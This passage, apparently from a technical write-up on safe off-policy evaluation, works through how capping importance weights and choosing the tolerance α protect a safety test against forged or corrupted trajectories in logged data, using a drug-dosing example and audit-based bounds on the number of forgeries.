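| none | 42.2% | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| one | 42.2% | 0.89 | 0.4 |
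| two | 14.1% | 2.67 | 0.7 |
| three | 1.6% | 8.00 | 1.0 |

The doctors' policy is worth 0.325 and the new policy 0.55. The user has 1,515 patients and allows for 15 forgeries, though all the records are genuine. The next table shows how the cap affects the test when α equals the worst-case rise for that cap.

| Cap $c$ | α | Expected estimate | Required estimate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
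| 8 (no effect) | 0.080 | 0.550 | 0.657 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.503 | 0.533 | 8% |
| 2.67 | 0.027 | 0.467 | 0.436 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.391 | 0.408 | 8% |
| 0.89 | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.362 | almost 0 |

The best cap is 2.67. Only 1.6% of patients have a larger weight, so a higher cap adds little to the estimate. A lower cap would also reduce the weights of the patients with two doses, who provide most of the evidence that the drug works.

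A user who started from α = 0.1 would have got a permitted cap of 9.9, which is above every weight in the log, and this excellent policy would have failed. Lowering the cap to 2.67 while leaving α at 0.1 wouldn't have helped, because the required estimate would still be 0.509. A user who lowers the cap should also lower α, to $c\,F_k$.

The cap must not depend on the returns in the test data. In this example, the weights and their frequencies follow from the two policies alone, so the user can apply the 4.2% rule before seeing any outcomes. In other problems, the frequencies may have to come from the training part of the log, where an attacker who has read the test data could try to steer the choice. One safeguard is to list five possible caps in advance and run the test with $\delta/5$ instead of $\delta$. The guarantee then holds whichever of the five the user chooses, but the sampling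 margin grows by 24%, and the chance of passing in the example falls from 97% to 74%.

With long episodes, there may be no good cap. For example, if episodes last ten visits and the policy is the earlier one that gives the drug with probability 0.75, only 2% of patients have a weight above 1. The best cap under the rule is then 1, and at that cap a policy can pass only by luck. More data would not solve this, because with an unlimited log and 1% corruption, the best cap would be 9 and the expected estimate would be at most 0.26, even if every patient had a perfect return.

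### When corruption matters more than sampling error

The amount by which the estimate must exceed $J(\pi_b)$ has two parts: $c\,s_n$ for sampling error and $c\,k/(n+k)$ for corruption. Corruption becomes the larger part once $k$ exceeds roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}$$

For 1,500 trajectories and $\delta=0.05$, this is 47, close to the 49 forgeries at which uncapped IS failed for the same reason.

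This number is a smaller share of a larger log. If 1% of the trajectories are corrupted, the two parts are equal at about 15,000 trajectories, and each adds 0.01 times the cap. Doubling the log then reduces the total from 0.020 to 0.017 times the cap, while halving the corruption instead reduces it to 0.015. For a large log, checking old records can therefore be a better use of money than collecting new ones.

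### The effect of a wrong $k$

If the user allows for $k$ forgeries but the log contains $mk$, the forgeries can raise the bound by up to about $m\alpha$ rather than $\alpha$, as in the earlier example with 30 forgeries instead of 15.

The test still gives some protection when $k$ is wrong. To pass, a policy needs a corrupted bound of at least $J(\pi_b)+\alpha$, so its clean bound must be at least $J(\pi_b)-(m-1)\alpha$. A policy that is worse than the doctors' by more than $(m-1)\alpha$ therefore passes with probability at most $\delta$. The error in $k$ weakens the guarantee from "no worse than the doctors" to "worse by at most $(m-1)\alpha$". With three times as many forgeries as expected ($m = 3$), this margin is 0.2 when $\alpha = 0.1$ but only 0.054 with the example's cap of 2.67, where $\alpha$ is 0.027, so a low cap makes a wrong $k$ less dangerous.

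Overestimating $k$ is safe, but it makes good policies harder to approve. If the user in the example had allowed for 30 forgeries instead of 15 and kept the same cap, the new policy's chance of passing would have dropped from 97% to 60%. With an allowance of 45, it would have been 9%.

### Where a bound on $k$ can come from

In general, no method can learn $k$ from the log alone, as the example with two drugs and 1,000 patients showed. The NeurIPS reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas who doubted that users could always bound $k$ expected the tightness of such bounds to vary widely between domains, and wondered whether the cap would shrink too much as $k$ grows for the method to be practical. The table above largely confirms this worry for logs with 10% corruption, because α = 0.1 leaves a cap of only about 1.1. At 1% corruption, whether the method is practical depends on how different the policies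 are.

Ozisik and Thomas suggest using the known error rates of the software that processes the data, such as language-processing or computer-vision software. Turning such a rate into a bound presents three difficulties.

An error rate gives the average number of corrupt trajectories, and the actual number can be higher. If each of 1,515 trajectories has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the average is 15, but a user who wants to be 99% sure of covering the actual number has to allow for about 25.

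Published error rates may also be per entry, while $k$ counts trajectories. If software misreads one visit in 1,000, about 2% of patients with twenty visits have at least one error.

Errors often come in batches. Ozisik and Thomas point out that 49 bad trajectories could be one morning's data from a misconfigured insulin pump, or the records of a self-driving car whose sensors stopped working in severe weather. A low average error rate does little to rule out such events, so the user has to ask how many trajectories one faulty device or compromised account could affect. If a log combines data from 20 clinics with 75 patients each, and one clinic's data may be bad, then $k$ is 75 and the cap can be at most about 2 when α = 0.1.

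An audit gives a firmer bound. Suppose staff check the records of 300 randomly chosen patients, out of 1,515, against the original documents and find no errors. If 14 or more records in the whole log were corrupt, the chance of finding no errors would be below 5%, so the user can set $k$ to 13. This bound can be wrong, so its error probability has to count towards δ. Splitting δ = 0.05 equally between the audit and the safety test raises $k$ to 16.

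This also helps decide whether to use the unverified records at all. A test on the 300 verified patients alone needs no allowance for forgeries, but the estimate must exceed $J(\pi_b)$ by 0.071 times the cap. With the whole log, $k=16$ and the split δ, the estimate must exceed $J(\pi_b)$ by only 0.046 times the cap. The unverified patients are therefore worth including unless the user must allow for corruption of roughly 4% or more.

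Auditors have to draw their sample after the log is final, since otherwise an attacker could add forgeries after the draw. An audit can't find an error that also appears in the original documents.

### Setting α from the difference between policies

Ozisik and Thomas acknowledge that a meaningful tolerance α may be hard to choose. They recommend using knowledge of how well different policies perform in the domain, especially the difference between good and bad ones. They also note that IS estimates are often small in practice, because most logged trajectories are much less likely under the new policy. A tolerance of 0.1 may therefore be larger than the estimate itself, even if it looks modest on a scale from 0 to 1.

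The required estimate turns this advice into a number. A policy that is better by $G$ can pass only if

$$\alpha\;<\;G\,\frac{F_k}{s_n+k/(n+k)}$$

With 1,500 clean trajectories, the fraction is 0.02 for one forgery, 0.24 for 15 and 0.61 for 75. At 1% corruption (15 forgeries), α should therefore be less than a quarter of the improvement the user hopes to find. The fraction is tiny for a single forgery because sampling error accounts for almost all of the required improvement.

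By this standard, the tolerances in the 2020 experiments were too large. The two diabetes policies differed by 0.073. If a policy were better than the behaviour policy by that amount, a test that allowed for 15 forgeries could approve it only with a cap below 1.8 and an α below 0.018. The smallest α that Ozisik and Thomas tried with IS was 0.1.

A small cap discards less of the weight when users choose a new policy that stays close to the old one. Tangri and Calliess (2026) take this approach in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, where policies trained in a simulator must pass a safety test on real data before deployment. Their training method penalises differences from the current policy, and their test caps the weights at about 2.7. They measure how much the cap discards by calculating the average capped weight, which would be 1 without a cap. It was 0.80 for a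 simulated running robot, 0.92 for a navigation task and 0.98 for a small grid, although episodes in the first two tasks lasted 1,000 steps. For the drug policy with a dose probability of 0.75, the same cap would leave an average of only 0.13 after ten visits.

Their test measures costs instead of returns, so capping errs on the unsafe side, as it did when the hospital recorded outcomes as losses. The formal guarantee assumes that no weight exceeds the cap, but average weights below 1 show that some did. Forged trajectories do less harm in this test because an attacker can do no better than add trajectories with zero cost. These lower the average cost only in proportion to their share of the log, however large their weights are.

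### Caps chosen for accuracy

Most analysts choose a cap to get accurate estimates from clean data, but recent results show that this criterion provides little information about security. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) compared caps of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100 on simulated advertising data in *Beyond IPS*. They used the capped weights to train a model that predicts clicks, then estimated the value of new ranking policies with it. At every level of similarity between the old and new policies, the average errors for caps of 10, 20 and 100 were within 0.52 percentage points of each other. A cap of 5 was somewhat less accurate when the policies differed a lot, and a cap of 1 was the most accurate when they were very similar.

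Malmir and colleagues used a cap of 100 in their main simulation and 20 on real traffic from Meta. Clean data gives little reason to prefer one cap to the other, but the choice would matter a great deal if 1% of the records were forged. If the clean records had an average weight of 1, forged records at the cap would make up about 9% of the total training weight with a cap of 10, 17% with a cap of 20 and 50% with a cap of 100.

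The benchmark *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* supports the same conclusion. When the log's design already kept weights at or below 50, reducing the cap to 10 left the average error unchanged, and reducing it to 5 raised the error by only 0.0005. In such a log, a cap of 5 can cut the worst-case damage tenfold with almost no loss of accuracy.

That isn't true of every log. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* gives an example in which the old policy nearly always takes one action and splits a small probability ε equally among 99 others. Each alternative has a weight of $99/\varepsilon$ when it appears. With ε = 0.1 and a cap of 10, an alternative's estimated value would be about 1% of its true value, so the old policy would look best even if it was poor.

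A formula for the most accurate cap can also move the cap in the wrong direction as the log grows. Liu and colleagues choose their threshold τ by minimising an upper bound on the mean squared error, and neither of the bound's two terms accounts for corruption. One term, which limits the bias, is the squared share of patients whose inverse treatment probability exceeds τ. The other is proportional to the variance and shrinks as the number of patients $N$ grows.

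An invented population shows what a third term would change. Suppose a share $1/\tau$ of patients have an inverse probability above τ, for every τ above 1. If a fraction ε of the records is forged, they can shift the estimate by about $\varepsilon\tau$. Adding the square of this shift to the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac{2\ln\tau}{N}+\varepsilon^2\tau^2$$

Without the last term, the best threshold is $\sqrt N$, the same rate Ionides recommended. It is 39 for 1,500 patients and 1,225 for 1.5 million. With 1% corruption, the best threshold is 9.8 for the smaller log and 10 for the larger one. More data reduce the variance but not the damage from a fixed share of forgeries, so that damage limits the best threshold to about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.
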